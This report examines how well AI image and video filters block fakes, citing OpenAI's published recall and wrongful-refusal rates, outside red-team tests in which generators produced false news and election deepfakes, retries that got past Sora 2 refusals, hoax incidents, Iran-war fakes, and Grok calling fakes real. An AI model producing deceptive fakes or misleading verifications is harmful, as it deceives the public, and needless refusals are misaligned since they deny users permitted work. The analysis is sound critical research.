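OpenAI has published even less about the filter that matters most for biological weapons. In April, after the expert's warning about Images 2.0, it tested the safety monitor on 772 images that broke its biological rules. It reported only that the monitor's recall and precision (the share of blocked images that really do break the rules) were "comparable" to those of its text filters. A test of that size can measure recall quite well, with a margin of error of about one and a half percentage points if the monitor caught 95% of the images.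 In September, OpenAI again called the results comparable and did not give the number of images.

A low recall figure might encourage people to keep trying, but it would also tell the public that the filter needs work.

### Harmless requests that filters refuse

A recall figure means little without the rate at which the filter refuses harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall. OpenAI published both figures for GPT-4o's image generator, using an automated test on instructions for illicit activities, including weapons. With only its checks on prompts and pictures, the system avoided rule-breaking output 97.2% of the time and wrongly refused 2.6% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the first figure rose to 97.7%, but wrongful refusals doubled to 5.2%.

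The system scored 99.9% for safety on the examples from human testers, but there were only 25. A system that failed 5% of the time would pass all 25 more than a quarter of the time. Also, 99.9% is not a possible fraction of 25, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or adjusted the result in some other way.

Refusals block more legitimate requests where the rules are vaguer. OpenAI allows violence in art and fiction but forbids some realistic, graphic violence, and the system had to tell the two apart when human testers asked for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. The chat model's refusals raised the safety score from 91.4% to 95.2%, but wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

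Most people never encounter these borderline cases. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the system wrongly refused only 0.7% of acceptable requests. Even a rate that low can produce many wrongful refusals, though. If one request in 10,000 sought dangerous instructions, and a filter caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the rest, it would block 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones out of every million. If OpenAI suspended every account after a single block, nearly everyone it suspended would be innocent, which is a good reason to look for patterns of blocked requests and have people review them.

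User complaints also give companies a commercial reason to loosen filters they tightened after a scandal. Little more than a week after Sora 2 launched, users complained that they could hardly make anything without a violation error, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*.

### Outside tests of fake news

Outside testers usually test whether a product will make a convincing fake, and have found far higher failure rates than developers report. In August 2024, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked three image generators to illustrate 20 false stories. Grok made pictures for 16, Midjourney for nine, and OpenAI's DALL·E for only two.

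OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, did much worse. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, tested it for NewsGuard with 20 recent false claims and got videos for 16, most of which looked like news broadcasts. One request, for pro-Russian Ukrainians derailing a train carrying Western aid, was close to a request for fake attack footage. Sora 2 made 11 videos on the first attempt and five more within two further tries, so retrying got past more than half of its initial refusals.

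Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why Sora 2 refused the other four claims. One was that Israel had orchestrated an attack on a British synagogue. Another was that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. Yet similar Sora videos of police had already drawn millions of views that month.

Sora 2 was strict where a simple rule applied. Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review described Sora as highly restricted. ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator allowed about half of them, and Grok allowed anything. A filter can check for a famous name or face, but it can't as easily check whether an event happened.

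OpenAI reported that its filters stopped 95.1% of violent Sora 2 videos and 96.8% of extremist or hateful ones, but none of the categories in its published results covered false news. A satirist and a hoaxer might ask for the same video, and OpenAI admitted that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to users under 18. But Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate misconduct, found in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that teenagers' accounts could make videos of school shootings.

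Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, seems to have had hardly any filter for fake news. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, gave it 30 false claims, and it made a convincing picture for every one at the first attempt, even though Google's rules forbid people to use its AI to mislead others. Sometimes it added persuasive details that nobody had requested, such as a real news anchor.

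These samples are small, so if Sora 2 makes 16 of 20 requested videos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The testers also choose the false claims themselves, and NewsGuard sells safety services to AI companies, so it benefits when their products look unsafe. Even with reasonable allowance for these problems, 30 out of 30 is not a good result for Google.

### The same tests in 2026

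Filters did little better in later tests on newer generators. In August 2026, the German fact-checking organization CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for pictures that imitated real news outlets' social media posts. The posts covered eight invented stories, including the German chancellor's resignation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot failed, and only Meta AI did well, according to PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással*, a Hungarian news report.

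The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, spent much of 2026 testing whether AI tools would make fake election content. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing fakes. The fakes included a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

The center repeated the test on six image generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT had sometimes produced realistic fakes in the earlier round, but in October it answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. This is a good compromise because teachers and satirists still get a picture, and nobody will mistake it for a photograph. Meta AI, by contrast, made a fake executive order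 on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

Ahmed also found that a product's safeguards could depend on its speed setting. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, while the fast version would leave the label off. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused. A company that tests only one mode can easily miss a gap like this, so OpenAI was sensible to publish separate results for the two modes of Images 2.0.

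ChatGPT's improvement seems to have been narrow. That same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures that spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI may have made ChatGPT more careful with ballots and voting machines than with embarrassing stories about politicians. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders.

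OpenAI's test, by contrast, had found that Images 2.5 showed users a rule-breaking political picture after less than 1% of adversarial prompts. The two tests used different prompts, but their different definitions of failure probably explain more of the gap. OpenAI counts a picture as a failure if it breaks the company's rules, while NewsGuard counts it if it supports a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate doing something they never did could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's. NewsGuard's definition is more useful to anyone worried about hoaxes.

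Ahmed recommends that companies treat election content as a category that needs extra caution. This is feasible because election fakes tend to contain something a filter can recognize, such as a ballot or a candidate's face. A fake attack contains less that a filter can recognize. The 2026 tests concentrated on elections and political news, so they show little about how generators respond to requests for an explosion at a real place. The results would probably be no better, since a picture of a burning office block may contain no famous person, gore or text, and film-makers often request such images.

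## Single fake images that moved markets, stopped trains and closed schools

On the morning of May 22, 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside an office building and claimed it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The building was not the Pentagon, and nothing had exploded. The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) traced the report through several accounts, many of which pass on financial news. The table combines the Post's times with DP Tribune's times for the Dow Jones share index.

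| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 10:04 | A user called Walter Bloomberg mentions an explosion on Discord, a chat platform |
| 10:04 | An account called OSINTdefender posts the report and the picture to its 336,000 followers |
| 10:06 | Walter Bloomberg repeats the report on Twitter, where it gets at least 730,000 views, and the Dow starts to fall |
| 10:10 | The Dow is down about 80 points, and a captain in the local fire department gets the first call about the explosion |
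| About 10:13 | The Dow recovers |
| 10:27 | The fire department says on Twitter that there was no explosion |

The picture came from the Facebook page of someone who claimed to work in Arlington, the Virginia county where the Pentagon stands. The page soon disappeared. One of the accounts that spread the story, Bloomberg Feed, had no connection to the Bloomberg news agency but did have a blue check mark, which Twitter had recently begun selling for $8 a month. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated the claim to more than three million followers. The Pentagon's police force had no check mark, and by 4 p.m. its repost of the denial had about a tenth as many views as the false report from the Walter Bloomberg account.

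Nate Hiner, the fire captain, took about five minutes to determine that the report was false. He had received no alert from the dispatch software, the list of active emergency calls showed nothing near the Pentagon, and nobody on social media described seeing an explosion. He then contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon police before posting the denial. Most of the 17 minutes between the first call and the denial therefore seem to have passed after he knew the report was false.

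### How much the market moved, and why

Reports differ on the size of the fall. The Associated Press fact check *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) reports a 0.3% drop in the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives 0.15%, with the index back above its previous close by 10:11. Even the larger drop was small. It amounted to roughly $100 billion on paper, but only people who sold in those few minutes lost money, and their buyers gained it.

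False reports can do far more damage to a single company, even without AI. In 2018, a false report about the finances of Farmland Partners, a real estate company, cut its share price by more than 40% in a day (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

The false Pentagon report very likely caused the fall in share prices. The timing fits closely, and Marcelo notes that gold and government bonds rose as shares fell, which is typical when investors are frightened. However, investors were also worried that morning that the US government might default on its debt. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a survey of incidents involving synthetic images, says only that the picture coincided with a dip.

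It is less clear that the picture itself moved the markets in 2023. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a financial newsletter, told Marcelo that many such moves come from automated trading programs that react to headlines within milliseconds. These programs can trade on a headline without processing a photograph. In 2013, a fake tweet about an attack on the White House also set off a quick drop in the markets, and it had no picture. The 2023 picture may have mattered mainly because it persuaded people with large followings to pass the story on.

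The fall also does not show that most traders believed the story. If they expected a real attack on the Pentagon to cut share prices by 5% (an invented figure), then thinking there was a 6% chance that the attack was real would lead to a fall of about 0.3%.

Shares recovered about 14 minutes before the fire department's denial, so the denial can't have caused the recovery. Other people had already noticed that the story was false, perhaps because the picture was poor. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Marcelo that the fence was irregular and the grass faded into the concrete. A 2026 generator would make fewer such mistakes, so a similar fall might last longer. Hiner's method would still work, though, because it didn't depend on the picture's quality.

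### The bridge at Lancaster

Late on December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the north-west of England. At half past midnight, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, learned of a picture on social media that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains over the bridge, which was undamaged, and sent staff to inspect it. It fully reopened the line at about 2 a.m.

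The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to Toase and O'Neill, in *Trains cancelled over fake bridge collapse image*, a BBC report. Network Rail held up some of these trains directly, but many others were late because delayed trains were in their way, some of them as far north as Scotland. (The BBC's headline said "cancelled", but Network Rail's figure was for delays.)

Few passengers noticed. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that most trains at that hour were freight or sleepers, and that sleepers normally run slowly enough to make up lost time. He was more concerned about the inspection team, because the call-out could disrupt its work for days. The same picture would presumably have caused much more disruption at eight in the morning.

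Nobody has shown that AI made the photo that stopped the trains. The law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) describes its origin as unverified. A BBC journalist gave it to a chatbot, which identified possible signs of manipulation, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can also find suspicious details in a genuine photo. The British Transport Police had no investigation under way, so the question may never be settled. Chinese authorities were stricter in a similar case. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, they detained a person who had published a fake video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated.

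The rail minister, Lord Hendy, told the House of Lords in a written answer on December 22 that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public (Hendy, 2025, *Railways*). He said it suspended trains and sent inspectors while also checking drivers' reports, cameras and the systems that monitor its structures. On this account, nobody at Network Rail had to believe the picture to stop the trains, although some press reports made the railway look gullible. Futurism's *Train Stopping*, for example, said that officials took the picture "at face value".

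When asked what the government would do to prevent AI-generated images from halting trains, Hendy announced no new measures, which suggests he thought the existing procedure had worked.

### Why it pays to act on a doubtful picture

Hendy was probably right. Call the chance that the bridge is really broken *p*, the cost of stopping the trains *C*, and the loss that stopping would avoid if the bridge is broken *L*. On average, it pays to stop and check whenever

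*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping the trains costs £20,000 and a train falling from a broken bridge would cost £50 million, including deaths and injuries. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the bridge is broken exceeds 20,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.04% (1 in 2,500). A controller who is 99.9% sure that a picture of the damage is fake should still stop the trains, because the remaining 0.1% is more than twice that threshold.

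The conclusion could hold even if the real figures were quite different. Stopping the trains might avoid only part of the loss, since a driver might see the damage in time or no train might be due for an hour. If stopping them avoided a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 0.4%, which is still very low after an earthquake.

It is tempting to think that better detection of AI images would solve the problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the damage is real, and the railway has a detector that labels 90% of fakes as fake but also wrongly labels 5% of genuine photographs as fake. If it labels this picture as fake, the chance that the damage is real falls to:

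(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.3%

That is a large improvement, but 0.3% is still about seven times the threshold, so the controller should stop the trains anyway. The detector would change the decision only if it mislabeled fewer than about 0.7% of genuine photographs. Even a perfect detector would show only that the picture was fake, and an earthquake could still have damaged the bridge.

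Faster physical checks help more. If a camera or nearby staff could confirm that the bridge was sound in nine minutes instead of ninety, and the cost fell in proportion, each hoax would cost £2,000 instead of £20,000. The threshold would also fall, to 0.004%, so the railway should stop trains for even less believable reports, but it would lose little by doing so. A live view of the bridge is also much better evidence than an analysis of the picture. Hiner's list of emergency calls was useful for the same reason. Such checks are much harder in a war, because few people can safely go and look.

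The calculation treats each report separately, which becomes a problem if fakes multiply. At £20,000 each, 2,500 hoaxes would cost as much as the accident the railway wants to prevent. As fakes became more common, the chance that any one picture was genuine would also fall, and could eventually drop below the threshold. The railway would then be right to ignore uncorroborated pictures from strangers, and would lose a source of genuine warnings. This is a more serious danger than one night's delays, though there is no evidence that it has happened yet.

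### AI-made threats against schools

American schools face the same decision far more often. David Jones, who heads a school police force in Kentucky, told the television station LEX 18 that his officers must treat every threat as credible until they can prove otherwise. This policy is sensible even though most threats are hoaxes, because closing a school for a day does much less harm than a shooting.

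In April 2026, authorities in Napoleonville, Louisiana, took a 14-year-old boy into custody for allegedly sharing a threatening AI-generated photograph. Local television station WBRZ reported in *Assumption High* that they charged him with terrorizing and found no weapons. The station did not describe the photograph or report that the school, Assumption High, had closed. Someone reported the threat at about 6:30 on a Monday evening, so the sheriff's office had the night to investigate before classes began.

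At another Louisiana school, Southside High in Youngsville, the picture showed a student who appeared to be pointing a gun near a window on campus, and the school ordered everyone to shelter in place. The student admitted that the image was AI-generated, and police again brought a charge of terrorizing, according to the radio station KPEL. When the school district said there had been no gun on campus, several parents objected that they had seen the photograph. In Bellingham, Washington, a 12-year-old admitted posting an AI-generated image of a gun on a middle school's campus and could face a felony harassment charge, according to MyBellinghamNow's *Bellingham student facing felony charge over AI gun threat*.

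AI can also make a threat appear to come from someone else. In October 2025, students in Kingston, Michigan, used AI and another student's photograph to make a threat against their school and posted it on Snapchat. The radio station WGRD reported that the FBI helped assess the threat. The student in the photograph, who had nothing to do with it, could easily have become the first suspect.

### The "Cat in the Hat" wave

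At the end of August 2026, posts spread on TikTok showing a sinister version of the Cat in the Hat, the children's book character, lurking outside homes and schools at night, according to ABC News's *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend* (Braun-Silva, 2026). Some posts threatened a named town, school or individual students, saying that the Cat was coming for them. Not all of the images were AI-generated, as FOX 5 DC's *Viral Cat in the Hat AI trend sparks safety warnings for schools* (2026) reported that the trend also included edited videos and real people in costume.

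The published descriptions mention a menacing figure but no weapons. In a notice to families in Siloam Springs, Arkansas, Russell (2026) described captions that contained threats or claims about imminent harm, and said the state's education department knew of no credible threat. In many of these posts, the threat was therefore in the caption, and the same words without a picture would also have worried a school, though far fewer people might have shared them.

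The only school that news reports name as having closed is Assumption High School in Louisville, Kentucky (not the Louisiana school of the same name), which closed on August 31, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend prompts warning from Georgia police*. Louisville police said they had found no credible threats connected to the trend. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports that the wave caused more than one closure. But its summary, *AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Threats Spark School Lockdowns and Arrests*, is itself AI-generated and names no school, so it is weak evidence that any others closed.

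Several schools chose less disruptive precautions. Caldwell County, North Carolina, kept classes going but watched its outside doors and campus traffic more closely, according to local news outlet The Paper. In Jefferson, Georgia, police planned extra patrols at schools, although the local videos mentioned no date or specific school and contained no actual threat. Like a faster bridge inspection, these measures let officials act on a doubtful threat with less disruption, in this case without sending everyone home.

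Keeping a school open does not prevent all of the disruption, however. In an August 2025 letter to parents about earlier threats, the Kenton County School District (2025) in Kentucky said that attendance had sometimes plummeted for days. Parents can weigh the risk as a railway controller does, and for them a missed day of school is a minor loss.

By early September, police had arrested more than ten juveniles nationwide, according to FOX 4's *Viral ‘Cat in the Hat’ trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas*. The charges varied widely:

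- In Florida, the Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office charged a 13-year-old with three counts of making a written threat to conduct a mass shooting and one of using a communication device to commit a felony.
- In Kansas, a 15-year-old faced two counts of criminal threat, according to Salina Post's *Kan. high school student faces charges after alleged TikTok threat* (2026).
- In Tennessee, a student faced a charge of threatening mass violence on school property, as NewsChannel 5's *Tenn. student faces mass violence charge after AI ‘Cat in the Hat’* reported.
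- In Berwick, Louisiana, police arrested four juveniles on charges from terrorizing to cyberbullying, according to WBRZ's *Law enforcement warns of viral 'Cat in the Hat' social media trend* (2026).
- In Grand Junction, Colorado, police arrested a 14-year-old on suspicion of harassment and interference with a school, then released him to his parents.

Some of this variation probably reflects what the posts contained, since naming a school in a threat is worse than putting a cartoon character on a dark street. State laws also differ. None of the charges depended on whether AI made the picture, which seems right, because a threat frightens people in the same way however it is made.

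### What AI adds to a hoax

People have disrupted schools on a larger scale without AI. NPR counted 182 schools where false calls about active shooters brought armed police between September 13 and October 21, 2022, and most of the calls came from fewer than a dozen phone numbers (THE Journal, *Reports*, 2022). In September 2024, threats by telephone, text and email forced lockdowns or canceled classes in at least a dozen states (Schulz, *Threats to schools force lockdowns and canceled classes*, 2024). Police arrested more than 700 children and teenagers in three weeks that month (The New York Times, *As School Threats Proliferate, More Than 700 Students Are Arrested*, 2024).

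Hoaxers don't need AI to get a picture either. In November 2023, a Wisconsin high school closed for a day because someone posted a photograph of a handgun on Snapchat and told people not to come to school the next day. WXPR's *Terrorist Threat charge being considered after social media threat shuts down LUHS* (2023), which reported the closure, doesn't mention AI.

Seven months before the AI-generated photograph, two students at the same Louisiana school allegedly posted that they were thinking of bringing a bomb to school, according to WBRZ's *Two Assumption High School students arrested for fake bomb threats* (2025). Deputies investigated and arrested them too. The AI picture seems to have produced much the same response as a sentence or two of text, though one pair of cases can't establish a general rule.

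AI can also generate audio for hoaxes. WZTV's *Tennessee student arrested for allegedly making AI-generated bomb threats* reported that two voicemails with bomb threats, apparently AI-generated, led a Tennessee school to evacuate in September 2024. Telephone hoaxes and AI hoaxes therefore overlap, and some hoaxes counted as ordinary calls may have involved a synthetic voice.

AI's clearest contribution is a convincing picture of a particular place. The Wisconsin photograph showed a gun that could have been anywhere, but the Southside High picture appeared to show one inside the school. Renée DiResta, a Stanford researcher who studied misinformation, told The Washington Post that anyone with Photoshop experience could have made the Pentagon picture, and probably a better one. She was right, but AI lets people without that experience, including most 12-year-olds, make such a picture in minutes.

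A fake picture can also keep affecting people after it has been corrected, as it did with the parents in Youngsville. A picture probably makes less difference to officials. If Network Rail treats a photograph like a telephone call, a call about a broken bridge would have stopped the same trains. AI may therefore increase the number and spread of hoaxes more than the damage each one does.

The evidence for this is thin. The 700 arrests in 2024 are not comparable with the ten or more in 2026. A newspaper reached the first figure by reviewing court records and news reports over three weeks, while officials mentioned the second in passing early in the wave. The 2024 threats also followed a shooting in Georgia that killed four people, which probably encouraged hoaxers and made schools quicker to close. Reporters are more likely to cover a hoax if it involves AI, and may never hear about an AI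 picture that a school principal recognized as fake and ignored. A proper comparison would need a record of every threat that a large group of schools received, including how it arrived, whether it involved AI and what the school did, but nobody appears to have published one.

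## Fake strike footage in the 2026 Iran war

Israel began striking Iran on June 13, 2025, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. About a week later, *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, an article by the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, reported that the three most popular fake videos had over 100 million views combined. Unlike the fire captain in Arlington and the railway inspectors at Lancaster, who could check what had happened, most people who watched these videos had no way to find out whether a building in Tel Aviv was still standing.

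One AI-generated picture, with 27 million views, showed dozens of missiles falling on the city. Many other fakes showed wrecked F-35s, the American-made fighter jets that Israel flies. Lisa Kaplan, who runs the analysis company Alethea, told BBC Verify that if all the clips were real, Iran would have destroyed 15% of Israel's F-35s. BBC Verify could not authenticate any of the clips. In one picture of a downed jet, the bystanders were as big as the nearby vehicles. One clip, with 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator game.

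The Iranian and Israeli governments both shared false material. Iranian state media posted an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35, and the Israeli military posted old footage of missile barrages unrelated to the war.

*The first AI war*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reports that fact-checkers expected recycled pictures after Israel's opening strikes but found none, because Iranians had posted so much real and graphic footage. AI-generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv appeared soon after Iran hit back. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) suggests that fakes surged because realistic AI video had become cheap and easy to make, and because real footage was scarce after Israel asked people not to share pictures of the places Iran had hit. Israel had a sensible military reason for the request, since such pictures can help an enemy correct its aim.

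### What the 2026 fakes showed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired at Israel, several Gulf states and American bases. By March 4, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*. Copeland reported for the BBC in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that the fakes his team found had hundreds of millions of views in total.

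A typical fake video showed missiles striking Tel Aviv, with the sound of explosions. BBC Verify found it in more than 300 posts, so removing any single post would have achieved little. Another, with tens of millions of views, showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames while a crowd ran towards it. Iran was firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states at the time, so residents and tourists had good reason to take the video seriously.

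Fabricated satellite images were new to BBC Verify's coverage of the conflict. On the first day of the war, Iran struck the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and BBC Verify confirmed several real videos of the attack. The next day, a fake satellite image that appeared to show extensive damage to the base began to spread. The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, shared it on X. The fake appears to be based on a real satellite image from February 2025, since three parked vehicles are in exactly the same places in both. Google's watermark detector showed that a Google AI tool had generated or edited the fake.

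The Bahrain picture was harder to dismiss than a complete invention would have been, because anyone who checked would have found true reports that Iran had hit the base. Those reports did not confirm the amount of damage in the picture.

The Tehran Times also posted AI-generated satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The pictures got almost a million views, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. A satellite picture has no faces or hands for a generator to get wrong, and it looks like evidence an intelligence agency would use. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that her checks were delayed because commercial satellite companies had restricted their pictures of the region. Restricting real pictures made fake ones more useful, as it had after Israel's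 request in 2025.

### Who made the fakes, and why

FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), a brief from a Washington policy institute that favors a hard line on Iran, attributes most of the fake videos to influence networks linked to the Iranian government. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had identified 151 false claims by late August. These overwhelmingly favored Iran, but only a handful had started with Iranian state media.

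Both accounts could be right, because covert networks and state broadcasters are different sources. Researchers at Clemson University found accounts that posed as ordinary people in Britain and Ireland, according to *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*, an article from the Indian news site The Quint. The accounts discussed subjects such as Scottish independence until they had followers, then switched to praising Iran, often with fabricated footage of attacks. Text in Farsi and data linked to Iran exposed the accounts. State media could also spread a false claim without inventing it. In the first week of the war, NewsGuard found 18 false claims by Iranian sources, as Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews.

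Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), said that 99% of the accounts spreading these videos were trying to exploit the company's payments to popular accounts. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because X does not publish how many accounts it pays. Bier gave one example, which appears in The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*. A man in Pakistan was running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos, and their names had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on February 27, the day before the war began.

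The payments seem to be small. Timothy Graham of the Queensland University of Technology estimated for BBC Verify that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. He also called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for accounts that qualify. At his rates, a billion such views would earn only $8,000 to $12,000, which is little for an American studio but could be worthwhile for someone in a poorer country who runs dozens of accounts and spends almost nothing on each video. Accounts may also benefit by gaining followers. In June 2025, Daily Iran Military, an account with no obvious ties to the Iranian authorities, doubled its followers on X to 1.4 million in six days.

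*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, examined two networks of about 20 X accounts each. Many of the accounts posed as news agencies, and one had changed its name 69 times. At least 80% of each network's reposts came from its own members. Two Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from one of the networks, but ISD found no other sign of state backing. It could not tell whether the accounts' owners wanted money or political influence.

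Iran's opponents also spread falsehoods. In June 2025, a widely shared AI video showed Iranians chanting "we love Israel" in Tehran. Researchers told AFP that in 2026, Iranian opposition outlets blamed Iran's government for a missile strike on a girls' school.

### X stops paying for undisclosed AI war videos

In the first week of the war, X announced that it would stop sharing revenue for 90 days with any creator who posted an AI-generated video of armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it. After a second offense, X would permanently remove the creator from the payment program. According to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026), X would identify these videos from data attached to the files or from Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers.

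Neither method is dependable. *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, from the American research institute Brookings, points out that files can lose their attached data and that few notes appear publicly. X shows a note only when volunteers who usually disagree both find it helpful, and the share of notes that pass this test has fallen.

Two weeks into the war, researchers saw little sign that the rule was working. Joe Bodnar of ISD said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded", according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). He said an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel had more views than Bier's announcement of the crackdown. Bier asked one paying subscriber to label a fake video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. The account ignored him, and the video stayed up, passing two million views. X did not respond when asked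 how many accounts had lost their payments.

ISD also found unlabeled AI videos with millions of views during the first month of the war. X later removed many of the accounts in the two networks, though ISD couldn't tell whether X knew they were working together.

There might have been even more fakes without the rule, so this evidence doesn't prove that it had no effect. Comparing the number of fakes before and after would be difficult because the war was only a few days old when the rule began. X could still publish how many creators it suspended and whether they kept posting fakes, which would at least show whether losing the money changed anyone's behavior.

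The rule would have left large gaps even if it had been enforced perfectly. It covers only AI videos, so a creator could still earn money from old footage of an explosion with a false caption, and apparently from a fabricated satellite photograph. It also allows AI war videos if they are labeled, and one labeled video of an attack on Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views for a network that ISD studied. A loss of income also cannot deter a government that pays for its own propaganda.

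The rule also applied only to X. Cyabra, which sells disinformation detection, found in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) that TikTok accounted for about 72% of the views of one large pro-Iran campaign. BBC Verify asked TikTok and Meta whether they would follow X's example, and neither replied.

### Why Grok called fakes real

Many users of X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, whether videos were genuine. In June 2025, they asked about one that showed a seemingly endless line of trucks carrying missiles out of a mountain. Rocks in the video moved by themselves, but Grok insisted that it was real, cited Newsweek and Reuters, and advised people to "check trusted news for clarity".

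DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, helps explain such mistakes. Grok repeatedly said that an AI video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv appeared to be real, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports confirmed that there was a war, but not that the video was real. A fake video of a likely event will pass this kind of check more easily than a real video of an unlikely one.

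Grok gave contradictory answers about an AI-generated video of destruction at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport. Its first answer was that the damage was real and came from a Houthi missile in May. Within minutes, it answered that the video probably showed an airport in Tehran (Euronews, 2025).

Grok made similar mistakes in 2026. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, describes a video in which missiles rained down on Israel and hit the ground silently. Grok identified it as real. In another case, a user posted a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station and claimed that it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Grok called the scene consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris, then later said it showed a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

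Fact-checkers publish Grok's mistakes because they are newsworthy, so these examples do not show how often it is wrong. Grok may do well on old pictures that fact-checkers have already debunked, but people most need an answer in the first hours after a new fake appears, when a chatbot can find plenty of true reports about similar attacks but no fact-check. In some of DFRLab's cases, Grok kept calling a video real even when a volunteer's correction was available.

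### How much of the false material was AI-generated

The clearest count of false content comes from the 2025 war. Researchers at the Israeli Internet Association examined 592 fact-checks by 50 organizations and found that more than 70% of the false content used real material in a misleading way, while about a fifth was AI-generated, The Jerusalem Post reported. For example, a video of a 2015 firefighting drill in China was presented as an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa. In *Ballistic Fakes*, Ring, a co-author of the study, calls AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating false content, but agrees that most of the misleading material was real footage from another time or place.

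The study also found that 72% of all the false content mainly served Iran, compared with 90% of the AI-generated content. Iran's supporters wanted pictures of damage that Iran had not inflicted, such as a particular Israeli jet lying in the Iranian desert, which an old video can't show.

The AI share seems to have risen by 2026, but the counts differ widely.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share involving AI |
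|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Internet Association | June 2025 war | 592 fact-checks about the war | About 20% |
| EDMO | June 2025 | 1,502 European fact-checks on all subjects | 10% |
| EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) | March 2026 | 1,690 European fact-checks on all subjects | 20% |
| The Quint | First 26 days of the 2026 war | Its own fact-checks about the war | Nearly 50% |
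| Brookings | Early 2026 | Community Notes on all subjects | 7–8% |

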